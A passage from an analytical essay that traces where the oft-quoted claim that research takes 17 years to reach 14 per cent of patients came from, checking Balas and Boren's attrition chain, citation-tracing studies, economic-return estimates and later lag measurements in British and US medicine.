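The last row, which rounds to fifteen years, comes closest to what Balas and Boren would have found with the right dates and their own choice of trials. Most of the reduction comes from cholesterol screening, the procedure for which assuming a start from zero is least defensible. If the calculation for cholesterol screening used the gain that surveys recorded between 1983 and 1990, about 4.3 points a year, the published 15.6 would rise to 16.6 instead of falling to 13.4. Correcting only the dates therefore does not make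 the number more reliable.

### Why half, and half of whom?

Balas and Boren doubted their own threshold, and in the same passage cited an article that found that practice guidelines did not guide practice. Official targets at the time were higher than that threshold. The national objective for 2000 was to vaccinate at least 60 per cent of older people against influenza and pneumococcal disease, and the proposed cholesterol objective was for at least 90 per cent of adults to have had a check within the previous five years.

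On the average line, each additional ten points of uptake adds about three years. Reaching 60 per cent takes 18.8 years, 80 per cent takes 25 and 90 per cent takes 28, not counting the 1.1 years at the journal. If a practice counts as adopted only when nearly all eligible patients receive it, these data give a lag of close to thirty years. The estimate becomes less accurate at higher thresholds because real uptake slows. Influenza vaccination had reached about 70 per cent 49 years after its landmark trial, and at the pace of the two decades to 2017 it might never reach 80.

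Which patients are counted can matter as much as the threshold. *Evolution in the Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a registry in Valencia, Spain, that recorded the use of thrombolytic drugs from 1995 to 2004. Among all heart-attack patients, use peaked at 48 per cent in 1999. Among patients whose heart attacks had produced a Q wave, a particular change on the electrocardiogram, it was 50 per cent in 1996 and 61.7 per cent in 2002. In the same hospitals, use therefore reached half of Q-wave patients 25 years after the 1971 trial, but had still not reached half of all heart-attack patients after 33 years.

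A prescription at discharge is also a generous end point, because some patients later stop taking the drug. In 2006, 98 per cent of privately insured heart attack patients left hospital with a prescription for beta blockers. NCQA later measured whether patients kept taking them, and the American College of Physicians' *Persistence of Beta-Blocker Treatment after a Heart Attack* (2017) gives a rate of 84 per cent for the 2014 reporting period.

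More use is not always better. After the American cardiology guidelines changed, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, dropped its measure of whether hospitals gave beta blockers on arrival, starting with discharges in April 2009. Hagsund, Olsson and colleagues (2020), in *β-blockers after myocardial infarction and 1-year clinical outcome*, note that the evidence for long-term use predates modern heart-attack care, and that the share of Swedish patients leaving hospital with a prescription fell between 2011 and 2015. According to *Optimising adherence to secondary prevention medications following acute coronary syndrome*, guidelines no longer recommend beta blockers for some patients who have had a blocked artery reopened and whose hearts still pump normally. The proper share of patients to treat has therefore changed since 1982, and a fixed threshold does not account for that.

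### Only practices that had already won

Balas and Boren give no rule for choosing the nine procedures. Medical authorities already recommended all nine, which is why rates of use existed; no one runs yearly surveys of treatments that doctors have considered and rejected. CDC tracked vaccination against a national objective, and NCQA compared health plans on measures it considered signs of good care.

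This selection could bias the result in either direction. Leaving out findings that never reached practice makes the lag look shorter, because those findings would have had the longest lags. But public bodies have the most reason to track a practice when too few patients are receiving it, so the sample probably also misses treatments that doctors adopted quickly, which makes the lag look longer. Tracking may itself speed up adoption. Use of beta blockers rose from about two thirds of patients to nearly all of them during the years when NCQA was publishing the rates. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without a sample chosen before anyone knew how the findings fared.

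The nine procedures can therefore suggest how long a practice takes to spread, given that it eventually becomes standard. They cannot give the expected wait for a newly published trial, because nobody yet knows whether its findings will reach practice. If even a small fraction of findings never do, the mean wait over all findings is infinite. The median wait is finite as long as more than half of findings reach practice, but according to the companion figure of 14 per cent, most do not.

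## Where does the companion figure of 14 per cent come from?

The 14 per cent is the product of four loss rates, which Balas and Boren put in the same diagram as their delays. On their account, researchers never submit 18 per cent of their studies for publication, and journals reject 46 per cent of the studies they do receive. Another 35 per cent drop out between publication and the bibliographic databases, and half of what the databases hold never gets into a review, guideline or textbook. This series of losses is the *attrition chain*. Multiplying the shares that survive each step gives the companion figure:

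Share surviving = 0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.144

The same rates applied to 1,000 completed studies give these numbers.

| Step | Loss rate | Studies lost | Studies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion to submission | 18% | 180 | 820 |
| Submission to acceptance | 46% | 377 | 443 |
| Publication to database entry | 35% | 155 | 288 |
| Database entry to reviews, guidelines and textbooks | 50% | 144 | 144 |

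Balas and Boren do not state the rates or the 14 per cent in their prose, but Green lists all four rates in his 2014 article. His 2008 article, *Making research relevant*, put the share of studies never submitted at 17 per cent. That would leave 14.6 per cent of studies, which rounds to 15, so the original rate was probably 18 per cent.

Green remarks that the chain includes no losses between guidelines and practice, on the assumption that practitioners eventually apply every recommendation and only the time varies. The 14 per cent is therefore the share of studies that get into reviews, guidelines and textbooks, and their benefit to patients is assumed. As an estimate of what reaches patients, the figure looks generous, since only about half of commercial HMO members with diabetes were receiving the yearly eye examination thirty-four years after the guideline.

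### What the four sources counted

Balas and Boren numbered their references in the order of the steps, so the numbering shows which paper supports which step. The sources are Kay Dickersin and colleagues (1987) for submission, Gideon Koren and colleagues (1989) for acceptance, an earlier paper by Balas (1995) for the databases, and a paper by Thierry Poynard and Harold Conn (1985) for the reviews.

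Dickersin and colleagues asked 318 researchers who had published trials whether they had also taken part in randomised trials that were never published. The 156 who replied reported 1,041 published trials and 271 unpublished ones, so 21 per cent were unpublished. The chain uses a slightly lower figure of 18 per cent, which may leave out trials that were still running. The true share was probably higher than the survey found, because everyone surveyed had published at least one trial. The usual reasons for not publishing were negative results and lack of interest. Dickersin and colleagues concluded that most of these trials stayed unpublished because nobody wrote them up and submitted them, not because journals rejected them.

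That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the next step, in which Balas and Boren say that journals reject 46 per cent of what they receive. Their source, a study by Koren and colleagues, examined 58 abstracts about babies exposed to cocaine in the womb, submitted to the Society for Pediatric Research during the 1980s. It did not examine journal submissions. The society accepted 28 of the 49 abstracts that reported harm (57 per cent) and one of the nine that reported none (11 per cent). The 46 per cent is almost certainly the difference between these two rates, which is 46 percentage points.

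If so, the rate in the chain measures bias, or how much worse negative abstracts fared than positive ones, but Balas and Boren used it as the loss rate for all studies. The society rejected 50 per cent of these abstracts overall, and using that rate changes the chain's result only from 14 to 13 per cent. A larger problem is that researchers can still publish a study after a conference rejects its abstract.

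The 35 per cent comes from an analysis of the methods used in randomised trials of how to organise and deliver health care. Balas and colleagues developed a quality score for such trials, and *Improving Preventive Care by Prompting Physicians* (2000) lists the features it covers, including whether the report contains a numeric table of the effects. The 35 per cent is probably the share of reports that lacked the necessary numbers. A reviewer who wants to pool results can't use a trial without them, but the trial is still in the database, so Balas and Boren put the loss one step too early.

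Poynard and Conn compared two ways of finding randomised trials in liver disease, a search by hand and a computer search of MEDLARS, the National Library of Medicine's index. The 50 per cent is presumably the share of trials that the computer search missed. Those trials had been published, and a patient reader could find them. When Balas's own team reviewed studies on prompting physicians, they searched the databases and then also went through unindexed publications and reference lists and asked colleagues.

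Green's 2008 explanations for the losses do not match these sources. He attributed the 46 per cent largely to problems of sample size, statistical power and design, but Koren and colleagues were writing about negative results. He reported that Balas attributed the 35 per cent mainly to inconsistent indexing, but indexing is the subject of Poynard and Conn's paper, the source of the 50 per cent. Green thought the 50 per cent arose because reviewers excluded studies that were not randomised trials, and argued that practitioners lose useful evidence that way. He may be right about reviewers, but Poynard and Conn counted only randomised trials, so their rate is not evidence for his explanation.

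### Can the rates be multiplied?

Multiplying survival rates is sound when each rate is measured on the studies that passed the previous step. These four rates come from different groups of studies, from randomised trials of many kinds to conference abstracts on one drug, and nobody followed a single set of studies from beginning to end.

Even within one field, multiplying the pass rates would give too low a figure if the same studies tended to fail at every step. Suppose that half of all studies have clear positive results and a 90 per cent chance of passing each of two steps, while the other half have a 10 per cent chance. Measured on the whole group, each step would have a pass rate of 50 per cent, so multiplying the rates would predict that 25 per cent of studies pass both steps, when in fact 41 per cent would. Negative results probably have this effect on the chain, since researchers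 are less likely to submit them and, on Koren's evidence, selectors are less likely to accept them.

The total also depends heavily on which obstacles count as a final loss. The next table uses the same four sources but applies them differently in the chain.

| Change to the chain | Share surviving |
|---|---|
| None (as usually quoted) | 14% |
| Koren's overall rejection rate of 50% in place of the 46% | 13% |
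| Dickersin's 21% unpublished in place of both the 18% and the 46% | 26% |
| The same, if reviewers also find the trials that a computer search misses | 52% |
| The same, if trials without full numbers also count as surviving | 79% |

In the last row, a study counts as lost only if it was never published. None of the rows is an estimate of how much research reaches patients. Balas and Boren's figure is near the bottom of the range because they counted rejected abstracts and badly indexed papers as permanently lost.

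The 14 per cent is also a share of papers, while people who quote it usually mean findings. Researchers often test a promising treatment more than once. If five teams test the same treatment, and each report independently has a 14.4 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.856⁵, or 54 per cent. For example, Balas and colleagues pooled 33 randomised trials of prompting and found that the combined result had shown a significant improvement in preventive care ever since the first trial, in 1976. Reviewers could have missed many of the later trials and reached the same conclusion.

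Some studies ought not to change practice. When a trial shows that a drug does not work, patients benefit if doctors don't prescribe it, but measures of uptake don't record that benefit. Green, who is critical of the filtering in general, accepts that it is fully justified for strictly biomedical treatments, where a poorly tested one could do great harm. The 86 per cent therefore includes studies that were lost through bad luck or bias, studies that helped by keeping an ineffective treatment out of use, and studies that were rightly filtered out. We cannot tell from the chain how many there are of each.

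### Who put the two numbers together?

The two figures were not always cited together. In 2001 the National Academies cited Balas and Boren for a lag of 15 to 20 years, but did not mention a 14 per cent survival rate in that passage. By January 2007 both figures had appeared in *JAMA*, in a commentary titled *Practice-Based Research*. Westfall, Mold and Fagnan, three American specialists in family medicine, wrote that it takes an estimated average of "17 years for only 14% of new scientific discoveries" to enter everyday practice, and cited Balas and Boren.

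They wanted the US National Institutes of Health to pay for more studies in ordinary local doctors' offices, because most patients see a doctor there while most clinical research takes place in academic centres. The 17-year and 14 per cent figures supported this argument, but the phrase "new scientific discoveries" changes what the 14 per cent is a share of. The attrition chain begins with completed studies, and three of its four sources dealt with randomised trials, which come long after a discovery.

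Westfall and colleagues report in their next sentence that Americans receive only 50 per cent of recommended care, which is hard to reconcile with a chain that has no losses after the guideline. The 50 per cent cannot be added as a fifth step to give 7 per cent, however, because it is a share of care and the 14 per cent is a share of studies.

The best-known wording, that it takes 17 years to turn 14 per cent of original research to the benefit of patient care, was circulating by 2008, when Green called it alarming and frequently quoted. He credited the estimates to Balas, which is fair, since the rates and the years both come from the diagram. It is unclear who first wrote the sentence. Green's footnote for the quotation cites the paper on prompting physicians, and a separate footnote cites Balas and Boren's article. The main text of the prompting paper does not make this claim. The 14 per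 cent it reports is the improvement in preventive care when staff attached the prompt to the front of the patient's record.

Green cited the prompting paper again in 2014, so his reference in both articles leads readers to the wrong source for the statistic. The 2014 version adds "clinical" in square brackets before "research", which brings the sentence closer to the sources. In the same paragraph, Green says that between 76 and 80 per cent of findings drop out along the way, but the four rates he then lists imply a loss of 86 per cent. Leaving out the 35 per cent loss, which he thought had probably shrunk since the 1990s, would give a total loss of 78 per cent, though he does not say that he did this.

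Writers who apply the 14 per cent to other fields, such as behavioural health, stretch it further. None of the four sources was designed to measure how many tested behavioural-health programmes come into use.

### Following 101 promises for twenty years

A more direct way to measure how much research reaches practice is to choose a set of findings and later count how many are in use. John Ioannidis and his team did this for basic science, and he summarised the results in *Materializing research promises* (2004). They searched six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for reports published between 1979 and 1983, and found 101 articles that clearly promised a major clinical application.

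Two decades later, five of the 101 promises (about 5 per cent) had led to something in licensed clinical use, and only one of the five had a major effect on medical practice. The numbers are small, so the data are compatible with an underlying rate of about 2 to 11 per cent. Three quarters of the 101 promises had not yet reached a randomised trial.

The count has two advantages over the attrition chain. Ioannidis's team started with the promises, not with the treatments that later succeeded, so the denominator includes the failures. They also followed the same 101 articles throughout, so they didn't have to multiply rates from different fields. Forecasters need a count of this kind to estimate the chance that a new finding will come into use.

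The 5 per cent, however, measures a different stretch of the path, so it does not correct the 14 per cent. The promises came from very early laboratory research, years before the kind of trial that Balas and Boren took as their landmark. About a quarter of the promises had reached a randomised trial after twenty years. If the five licensed applications were all among them, roughly one in five of the tested promises had succeeded by then. That is fairly close to 14 per cent, but probably by coincidence, because being licensed for use is different from being described in a textbook. Some of the untested promises may also have succeeded after the count stopped at twenty years.

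Industry involvement in the original article was the strongest predictor that a promise would reach a randomised trial. Ioannidis took this to suggest that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start, and seldom pick up independent work, which is often publicly funded. But companies may have picked out the more promising ideas before the articles appeared. The count is consistent with both explanations.

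Ioannidis also doubted that poor translation fully explained the low rate. He suggested that basic scientists of the period had often made claims too early, based on one or a few biological pathways in diseases that turned out to involve dozens or hundreds of genes. If he is right, many of the 96 promises that had not reached licensed use failed because they were wrong, and faster or more thorough translation would not have helped.

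## Why did other studies also arrive at seventeen years?

At least three sources besides Balas and Boren put the lag at seventeen years. Morris and colleagues name two of them: a team led by Jonathan Grant, which studied the care of newborn babies, and a 2009 book by K. Wratschko on alliances in the pharmaceutical industry. The third is a 2008 estimate of the economic return on British medical research. This agreement is not strong support for the figure, because the four intervals have different start and end points, and the 2008 study assumed its seventeen years instead of measuring them.

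### Tracing newborn care back through its citations

Grant, Green and Mason (2003) were mainly interested in how much basic research, done to understand how something works, contributes to new treatments. In *From Bedside to Bench*, they set out to check a well-known answer that Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps had published in *Science* in 1976. Comroe and Dripps were responding to Project Hindsight, a 1966 study in which the US Department of Defense concluded that university research had contributed very little to new weapons. The two asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine, listed 137 bodies of knowledge that those advances had needed, and picked out 529 key articles. By their count, 41 per cent of the articles had no clinical aim, and 62 per cent of the entries in their classification were basic research.

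Grant's team first tried to repeat this work for neonatal intensive care, following the original method as closely as possible (Mason, Green and Grant, 2001, *Factors that lead to advances in neonatal intensive care*). The method proved unworkable, partly because nobody could say how much earlier knowledge to count as necessary. For example, doctors fully adopted steroids for women about to give birth early only after a researcher had pooled the results of several trials, so the statistical theory of pooling trials would have to count as necessary too.

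The team therefore replaced expert judgement with citations. Guided by a survey of neonatal staff, they chose five advances: mechanical ventilation, artificial surfactant (a substance that stops premature babies' lungs from collapsing), steroids before birth, feeding through a vein, and ultrasound. For each one, they searched the Science Citation Index, a database of papers and the works they cite, for papers published between 1995 and 1999, which became the first generation. They then collected everything those papers cited, kept the most-cited 5 per cent as the second generation, and repeated the process twice to reach a fourth. For surfactant, the 321 first-generation papers cited 5,402 different works, of which the team kept 306.

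The lag is the gap between the median publication years of the first and fourth generations.

| Advance | Median year, first generation | Median year, third generation | Median year, fourth generation | Lag over three generations | Lag over four generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial surfactant | 1996 | 1986 | 1983 | 10 years | 13 years |
| Mechanical ventilation | 1997 | 1985 | 1980 | 12 years | 17 years |
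| Steroids before birth | 1997 | 1985 | 1980 | 12 years | 17 years |
| Ultrasound | 1997 | 1984 | 1980 | 13 years | 17 years |
| Feeding through a vein | 1997 | 1981 | 1976 | 16 years | 21 years |

The mean and the median of the last column are both exactly 17 years. If the team had stopped at three generations, the mean would have been about 13 years. A fifth generation, if it lay as far behind the fourth as the fourth did behind the third, would have raised the mean to about 21. Grant and colleagues point out that going back further would lengthen the time. *Basic research and health* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), the journal version of the study, gives the result in its abstract as "about 17 years", without the range or the number of generations.

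This interval does not start at a treatment's discovery or end at its adoption. It ends with the first generation, which consists of recent papers about an advance that hospitals might have been using for years. It starts with the fourth generation, and half of the fourth-generation papers on steroids appeared in 1980 or later, although researchers had published a trial in pregnant women in 1972. For surfactant, the median year of the fourth generation is 1983, three years after a trial in babies.

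The history of steroid treatment before birth, which the 2003 report also describes, gives much longer lags. In 1969 the physiologist Mont Liggins reported that lambs born early after hormone treatment had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated lambs died of breathing failure. The trial in women followed in 1972, the British obstetricians' professional body issued guidance in 1995, and use was widespread by 1999. The lag to widespread use is 30 years from the sheep experiment and 27 years from the trial, and the lag from the trial to the guidance is 23 years, compared with 17 years by the citation method.

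Grant had already used the citation method in a study of British clinical guidelines, published in 2000, which also found that fourth-generation papers took about 17 years to feed into a guideline. The 2003 report calls the two studies independent, but they share an author, a method and the choice of four generations. Their agreement suggests that the method gives similar results on different material, probably because researchers in most medical fields tend to cite work that is a few years old. In the neonatal study, each step back took an average of 5.7 years. Morris and colleagues list the guideline study with a typical lag of 8 years, presumably because they counted only the papers that the guidelines cited directly.

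### Seventeen years as an assumption

*Medical Research: What's it Worth?* (2008) estimated what the United Kingdom gained from public and charitable spending on cardiovascular research between 1975 and 2005. Its authors came from Brunel University's Health Economics Research Group, the Office of Health Economics and RAND Europe. They expressed the gain as an internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate the money spent would have had to earn to match the value of the benefits. Morris and colleagues report a total return of 39 per cent a year, of which 30 points came from effects on the wider economy and 9 from better health.

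The health part depends heavily on the lag, because a benefit that arrives later is worth less today. A simplified case with a single payment and a single benefit shows why:

Value of the benefit = £1 × 1.09¹⁷ = £4.33

To return 9 per cent a year over 17 years, a pound spent on research must produce £4.33 of better health at the end. If the same £4.33 arrived after 10 years, the return would be 15.8 per cent a year, and if it arrived after 25 years, 6.0 per cent. In the study itself, spending and benefits were spread over many years, and the health return fell from 13 per cent with a 10-year lag to 6 per cent with a 25-year lag.

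The report's closing chapter, *Our contribution, our conclusions and main reservations, and a research agenda*, calls speeding up any stage between basic research and health gains a "guaranteed" way to improve the return. That is true only if the benefits stay the same size, and skipping a safety trial to shorten the lag could reduce them.

Seventeen years was an assumption in this calculation, not a result. According to Morris and colleagues, the typical gap between the publication of cardiovascular papers and the guidelines that cited them was 13 years. The 2008 study added an assumed three years between funding and publication, and also took other studies of time lags into account. That makes sixteen years, so the last year probably came from those other studies or from rounding. For mental health, the study found a typical gap of 9 years between publication and guideline.

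### Do the intervals match?

Wratschko's seventeen years is the highest of three figures for the time from drug discovery to market. Morris and colleagues list them as 10, 12 and 17 years, and note that Wratschko's book took them from earlier literature. The interval ends when a company can sell the drug, whether or not any doctor prescribes it.

| Estimate | Start point | End point | Years | Source of the number |
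|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren, 2000 | Submission of a landmark trial | Use in half of eligible patients | 17 | Projection from nine procedures |
| Guideline study, 2000 | Fourth generation of cited papers | Clinical guideline | About 17 | Citation tracing |
| Neonatal study, 2003 | Fourth generation of cited papers | Papers from 1995–99 on the same advance | 13 to 21 | Citation tracing |
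| *What's it Worth?*, 2008 | Spending on research | Health gains | 17 | Assumption based on guideline lags and other studies |
| Wratschko, 2009 | Drug discovery | Market | 10 to 17 | Earlier literature |

These intervals overlap, but some cover largely separate parts of the path. Companies usually have to complete trials before selling a drug, so Wratschko's interval would often end at about the point where Balas and Boren's begins. If both were right about a typical drug, getting from discovery to half of patients would take about 29 years using Wratschko's middle figure of 12, or 34 years using the upper one. The two estimates therefore can't both be the time that research takes to reach practice. Nor does either confirm the other, because a drug could take 12 years to reach the market and then five or fifty to reach half of patients.

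The 2008 study's interval should be longer than Balas and Boren's, since it starts when research is funded, some of it basic, and ends when patients are healthier. If the longer interval is also seventeen years, Balas and Boren's estimate would be too high for cardiovascular disease, or much of the money would have gone to research that was already close to use.

### Coincidence, a ceiling or selection

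Morris and colleagues ask whether the agreement is a coincidence or might arise because long lags are hard to measure. Citation indexes, other records and people's memories go back only so far, which might limit the length of the lags that studies can find and bring their averages closer together.

The neonatal study lets us check whether old papers were hard to trace. If they had been, the team should have found a smaller share of them with each generation back. Across the five advances, the team located 92 per cent of the papers selected for the second generation, 92 per cent for the third and 93 per cent for the fourth, and some of these papers were decades old. The lag stayed near seventeen years because the team decided to stop after four generations, and there is no sign that the records were running out.

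The ceiling does not explain the other figures either. Balas and Boren did not trace citations back in time, and their own method implies 45 years for clot-dissolving drugs. Researchers who worked from historical accounts have reported very long lags, including one of 306 years for the electrocardiogram, which Morris and colleagues list from Comroe and Dripps. Missing records may well shorten some lags in the literature, but there is no clear sign that they shortened any of the seventeen-year estimates.

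The matching figures could plausibly be a coincidence, because so many lags have been published. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers, several of which gave a low, a typical and a high figure. If twenty published lags were each equally likely to be any whole number of years from 10 to 25, the chance that at least two of them were seventeen would be about 36 per cent. Real lags are not spread so evenly, so this is a rough guide. The match is also only approximate, since Balas and Boren's total ranges from about 15 to 18 years when their dates are corrected, and the neonatal lags run from 13 to 21.

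Some of the agreement also comes from how people have used the numbers. The best evidence is how Morris and colleagues treat Wratschko's range. They say in their introduction that Wratschko estimated a lag of seventeen years, but they list seventeen as the highest of three figures in their table and call it the highest limit in their discussion. A reader who saw only the introduction would count Wratschko's as a third study that found seventeen years. The reader would presumably also have counted it if seventeen had been the middle figure and 25 the highest.

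The 2008 study is the clearest case of an earlier estimate influencing a later one, because it took other studies of time lags into account when it settled on seventeen years. Grant worked on it, and he had already found lags of about seventeen years in both of his citation studies, the guideline study and the neonatal study. He also co-wrote the 2011 review by Morris and colleagues, which brought these results together. This overlap does not suggest that anyone adjusted a result to fit. The review is openly sceptical about the agreement, and the neonatal report publishes the median years from which anyone can recalculate the lags.

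Balas and Boren's article and Grant's guideline study probably matched by coincidence. Both appeared in 2000 and used unrelated methods, so neither team is likely to have taken the number from the other. The neonatal study then repeated the guideline study's method, the 2008 study drew partly on earlier estimates, and Wratschko's figure of seventeen years attracted notice because it matched a number people already knew.

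## How long have measured lags been?

Researchers have measured lags as short as a few months and as long as several decades, and much of the difference comes from the start and end points they chose. The closest repeat of Balas and Boren's calculation, which covers five practices in cancer prevention and screening, gives an average of about 15 years from a landmark study to use by half of eligible people. Other teams measured different intervals, starting from the discovery of a treatment or stopping at a licence, a national policy or a famous paper.

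Morris and colleagues gathered the measurements that existed by 2011. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) traced well-known treatments back to their first description. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, followed seven interventions into British policy. Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021) measured the lags for five cancer practices for the US National Cancer Institute. Phipps's *17 years from research to impact* reports lags for Hong Kong that the company Vertigo Ventures calculated in 2022 from case studies written by universities.

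| Study | Start point | End point | Sample | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Varies | Varies | 23 papers | Months for steps in publishing, 306 years for the electrocardiogram |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | First published description or patent | First highly cited article claiming a benefit | Treatments with an article cited at least 1,000 times | Median 24 years, middle half 14 to 44 |
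| Hanney and colleagues | Choice of a defined intervention for testing | Start of national roll-out in the UK | Seven case studies, giving nine lags | 18 to 54 years |
| Khan and colleagues | Landmark study | Use by half of eligible people in the US | Five cancer practices | 13 to 21 years, average 15 |
| Vertigo Ventures, in Phipps | Research that a university credits | Impact that the university claims | 264 highly rated case studies in all subjects | Averages of 11 to 19 years in four health fields |

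### Short steps and long journeys

Morris and colleagues could compare few of the 23 papers they reviewed, and only Balas and Boren's measured the lag through to routine use. Many of the others time steps around publication, whose dates researchers can look up. Delays in getting a grant or ethical approval leave fewer records, so published totals may miss them.

Single steps often take months. At two cancer centres on opposite sides of the Atlantic, four to five months passed between the application to run a trial and the enrolment of patients. Trials of cancer drugs took about 5 to 19 months to get from a conference abstract to a full paper.

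John Ioannidis's study of AIDS trials shows why the medians of such steps can't simply be added. The median time was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 years from completion to submission and 0.8 years from submission to publication, for a sum of 4.8 years. But the median from registration to publication was 5.5 years. When each step has a few very slow cases, the median of the whole usually exceeds the sum of the medians. A total lag calculated by adding medians would therefore tend to be too short, even if one team had measured every step on the same trials.

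The wait also depends on what the researchers found. At an Australian hospital, studies with positive results typically took between 3.9 and 5.7 years to get from ethical approval to first publication. For negative or inconclusive results the lower limit was 6.9 years and there was no upper limit, presumably because many were still unpublished when the count stopped. A later review put the average difference at just over a year. Morris and colleagues point out that this average covers a range of four to five years for positive trials and six to eight for the others, so the difference could be as large as four years.

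Drug development gives longer lags. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *Literature review on time lags in areas relevant to the private sector*, added nine studies of it. Almost all of them measure the time until a regulator licenses the drug, but they start counting at different points. Biological drugs took an average of 8.1 years from the first trial in people: 19.5 months in Phase I, the small safety trials, 29.3 months in Phase II, 32.9 months in the large Phase III trials and 16 months with the regulator. A study that counted from preclinical work, before any human had taken the drug, found a lag of 12.5 years. One that counted from the discovery that made the drug possible found a mean of 24.4 years and a median of 19, with individual drugs ranging from 7 to 67.

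One of the nine studies, by Mansfield, could not have found a lag longer than 15 years because it considered only academic research from the 15 years before a product reached the market. The average lag was 8.8 years for products introduced between 1975 and 1985 and 8.5 years for those introduced between 1986 and 1994.

In 11 European countries, settling a drug's price and reimbursement after authorisation took an average of 88 to 392 days, depending on the country. Uptake in Balas and Boren's sense could only begin after that.

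### From first description to famous paper

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues chose treatments that researchers had claimed to be effective in an article published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times. They treated the first such article as the moment when medicine widely accepted the treatment. They measured the lag from the earliest paper on preparing, isolating or synthesising the substance, or from the earliest patent if that came first.

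The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. When the team counted from the first substance in the same class instead, the median rose to 27.

The team also checked which claims had survived later research. The median lag was 44 years for treatments whose benefit later studies had contradicted or found to be smaller, and 17 years for the other treatments. The slower group included vitamin E, oestrogens and plant compounds called flavonoids. All had been available for decades when non-randomised studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large gains in survival from them.

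The 44-year lag for vitamin E mostly reflects the age of the substance, which chemists had isolated long before those studies appeared. It does not mean that doctors ignored good evidence for 44 years. Faster uptake would not have helped patients if the benefit was not real. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that large claims for old treatments deserve extra caution.

The lag for the treatments that held up was also 17 years, but this match with the familiar figure is as loose as the others. The lag runs from the description of a substance to a much-cited paper, whether or not half of patients were receiving the treatment by then. Counting from the wider drug class raises it to 22 years.

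David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who discussed the paper for Science-Based Medicine, gives the example of Judah Folkman's 1971 proposal to treat cancer by stopping tumours from growing new blood vessels. By Gorski's account, a therapy took thirty years to reach people. He adds that other researchers had suspected the importance of those vessels decades earlier, so someone could argue for a much longer lag.

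A search that works back from famous papers misses treatments that never became famous. Only five of the 101 promising laboratory findings that Ioannidis counted reached licensed use in about two decades, which suggests that there are many such treatments.

### Seven interventions on a common set of dates

Hanney and colleagues wanted to measure lags that were comparable across different kinds of treatment. They began with a "process marker" model by William Trochim and others, which represents research as a series of events with definite dates, such as a patent application or the first study in humans. A lag is the time between two named events. The model had too many events to trace in practice, so Hanney's team collected nearly 200 possible markers, cut them to about 130 and finally kept 11, which they called calibration points. These include the recruitment of the first patient, the main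 publication, the first systematic review, the UK licence, the first national policy and the point when the intervention becomes standard practice.

They then placed the events on parallel tracks for discovery, research in humans, reviews, policy and practice. On each track they counted only the time until work on the next track began. For example, a British study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous swellings in the body's main artery, started in 1984 and reported in 1991. A large randomised trial had already begun in 1989, so the team counted five years for that step instead of seven. Balas and Boren's delay chain cannot represent such an overlap, because each of its steps starts when the previous one ends.

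The team started the count for each case when researchers had defined a clear intervention and chosen it for testing, and ended it when a concerted national roll-out began in the UK. The cases were amlodipine (a blood-pressure drug), olanzapine (an antipsychotic), aneurysm screening, measures against smoking, cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking therapy) for depression and for schizophrenia, and services that treat schizophrenia early. The smoking case has three versions with different start or end points. All figures in the next table are in years.

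| Case | Definition to first human research | First human research to large trials | Large trials or human research to first review | First review to first policy | First policy to roll-out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Aneurysm screening | 0 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Evidence on passive smoking to widespread smoking bans | 14 | Not applicable | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
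| Link between smoking and illness to ban on television advertising | 12 | Not applicable | 6 | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| Link between smoking and illness to wider advertising ban | 12 | Not applicable | 6 | 30 | 6 | 54 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | Not applicable | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | Not applicable | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Early intervention for schizophrenia | 6 | Not applicable | Reviews came after roll-out | 7 (from human research) | 5 | 18 |

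The nine lags have a median of 26 years, and all are longer than seventeen. Hanney's team expected this because they followed each intervention from its beginnings, while the older British studies averaged over all the research that guidelines cited. Some of the team's dates are estimates.

Other reasonable start and end points would change the totals. The olanzapine lag is 20 years in the table, but the same case study covers 28 years from the early research to the recommendation by NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on treatments. Amlodipine first entered British guidance as a third choice for high blood pressure and became a first choice only after a later trial, so its 23 years end well before it was standard treatment. The zeros for the two drugs mean that the policy and the roll-out happened at the same time, not that half of patients received the drug at once.

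Part of the wait for a policy on olanzapine arose because NICE did not exist until 1999, so it could not have advised on the drug earlier, however strong the trials were.

Hanney's team also argued that some of the time was useful. Screening finds some aneurysms that would never have burst, and the men who have them then face serious surgery they don't need. Only a large trial could show whether the programme would prevent more deaths than it caused, and the 14 years before the first review included that trial. The team proposed calling the whole interval "time elapsed" and keeping "time lag" for avoidable delay. They saw more avoidable delay early on, in the discovery work behind amlodipine and the talking therapies.

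All seven interventions came into use. The team picked them partly because British funders had supported the research and partly because they expected to find the records, and warned against generalising from so few.

### Five cancer practices and half of patients

Khan and colleagues followed Balas and Boren's design but replaced its weakest part, the assumption that use grew in a straight line from zero. They looked for practices with a landmark study, an official guideline and data on use over time, and used the data to find the year in which use passed 50 per cent. To identify the landmark study, they took the earliest trial that the guideline cited, checked that no trial came before it, and asked experts at the National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration to confirm the choice.

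| Practice | Landmark study | First guideline | Half of eligible people | Study to guideline | Guideline to half | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1971 | 1980 | 1992 | 9 years | 12 years | 21 years |
| Doctors' advice to stop smoking | 1979 | 1996 | 1992 | 17 years | −4 years | 13 years |
| Bowel cancer screening | 1993 | 1996 | 2008 | 3 years | 12 years | 15 years |
| HPV test alongside a smear test | 1999 | 2004 | 2013 | 5 years | 9 years | 14 years |
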